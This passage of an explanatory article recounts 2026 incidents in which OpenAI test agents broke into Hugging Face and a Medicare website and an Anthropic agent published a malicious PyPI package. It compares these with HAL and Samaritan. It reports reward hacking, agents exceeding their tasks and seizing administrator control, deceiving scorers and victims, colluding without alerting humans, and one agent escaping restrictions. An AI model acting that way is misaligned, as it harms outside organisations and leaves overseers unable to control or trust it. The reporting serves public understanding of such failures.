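| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the software store, and OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
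| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand how significant the message board was. The company stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and removed ExploitGym from its tests. METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder.

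In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these public. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims.

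### Medicare: twelve weeks before anyone told the government

On 18 June an OpenAI model that was searching for answers during an evaluation opened non-public statistics on a Medicare website. OpenAI says it saw no personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, when it emailed a publicly available address.

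Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Kwon agreed that without the email, the breach might never have come to light. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Australian government set up a task force and is considering making companies report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI was responsible for only some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes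 emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra too.

### Anthropic: a package that did not exist

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes one case. The setup instructions for a test required an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 to use a software package that did not exist. The agent wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code.

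The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A security scanner installed it, exposing login details that the agent used to enter a security company's systems. PyPI removed the package.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack the company searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

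### No machine protected people from the others

In Person of Interest, the Machine fights another AI, Samaritan. Nothing like that happened during the Hugging Face attack. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Many had written that it was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One explained its decision to carry on by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

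Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the attack malicious and refused to take part, but did not warn anyone. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it.

The agents occasionally restrained each other. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system. The objecting agent used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face logins. It objected to a polite email while taking part in a break-in, whereas the Machine and Samaritan each have a settled view of how to treat people.

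These agents also differed from HAL in how they treated their own survival. HAL kills to avoid disconnection, whereas some of the agents ran experiments that were likely to crash them, because the results would help the others. Many of these volunteers believed they had already failed their own task and so had little to lose. Agents that weren't trying to save themselves still did real damage.

A second AI might have helped if people had put it in place. OpenAI offers customers a system in which one model reviews another's risky actions before they happen. The company tested this reviewer on some of the recorded runs and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI sells the product. The reviewer is also much more limited than the Machine, since it only checks actions that people have told it to check.

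The attack resembles *The Thing* in that the agents could not be sure who they were dealing with. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages with a code that only the sender could produce, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

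Like Dr Copper with his donors, the investigators had to rely on a source they could not be sure of. They could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made their account too charitable.

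### Where the behaviour came from

Attacking another company to get a better mark is reward hacking on a large scale. OpenAI searched its records for the origin of this behavior and found that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model, as did attempts to break into parts of the computer system that a task did not involve.

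The models' tendency to cooperate probably has a similar source. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to settings without that tool.

This is better evidence that rewards caused the behavior than that stories about hostile AI did, though neither OpenAI nor the investigators tested whether such stories played a part. Some of the agents' language sounds borrowed from fiction or games. They called themselves a collective, and one asked another whether it would accept "permadeath". But fiction and games may have supplied the agents' vocabulary without causing their behavior.

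Some of what the agents did in the attack looked like ambition, even without hatred. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed a general interest in getting hold of logins or shared computing systems, and by 13 July the agents had again taken administrator control of OpenAI's software store. Unlike Samaritan, which wants power so that it can reorganise society, these agents gathered it because it might help them pass a test, as the usual argument about power-seeking would predict.

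### The people in charge

The agents in the test were in a position rather like HAL's in Clarke's account. They had to obtain the code and use one particular flaw, but in an impossible task they could not do both. The agent told to install a nonexistent package had a similar problem. These agents could have stopped and reported the difficulty, as could those in the impossible programming tasks. OpenAI had trained its research model to keep going, and it rarely gave up.

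Greer has to trick officials into letting him switch Samaritan on, but nobody tricked OpenAI. The company removed the safeguards for a sensible purpose, gave many agents access to one store, and restarted the tests a few days after finding that agents had taken control of the store. In *2001*, Mission Control tells the crew about HAL's mistake at once. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May, but the people in charge of responding in July still did not know its significance.

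The secrecy in the Medicare case also recalls *2001*, where the people most affected are the last to know. But officials in Clarke's novel order HAL to conceal the truth, while OpenAI's delay, by its own account, came from caution and from not knowing whom to tell. Such a delay needs a different remedy from a conspiracy. A mandatory reporting deadline would have helped the Australians even if everyone at OpenAI meant well.

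### Whether the incidents prove the stories right

Someone who takes the films as warnings could reply that these differences don't matter much. The films' central warning is that people will build machines that act against their wishes and will find out too late, and in 2026 that happened to two leading companies. Learning that the intruder was trying to get a good mark does little to help the victim of a break-in. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and described it as the first known case of a group of agents attacking others without authorisation.

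The record supports much of this. The agents broke rules they had correctly described in their own reasoning, and their doubts seldom stopped them. They tried to deceive the scorer and, less often, the people they were attacking, for example by giving malicious files harmless descriptions. The company's good intentions did not prevent any of this, and its first round of repairs may not have been enough either. California alleges that on 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions during training, and that the run continued for two hours after the company's systems had detected the problem.

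The record does not support the larger fear that machines will turn on humanity. None of these agents is known to have injured anyone or tried to escape human control for good. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. OpenAI reports that its usual instructions and software made such break-ins more than 100 times less likely in its own preliminary experiments. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Delangue, whose company was the victim, still puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at "close to zero". That is his personal estimate, and the investigation did not measure this risk.

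To settle the argument, it would help most to know whether the same agents would have done something much worse if it had seemed useful. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that question from their investigation.
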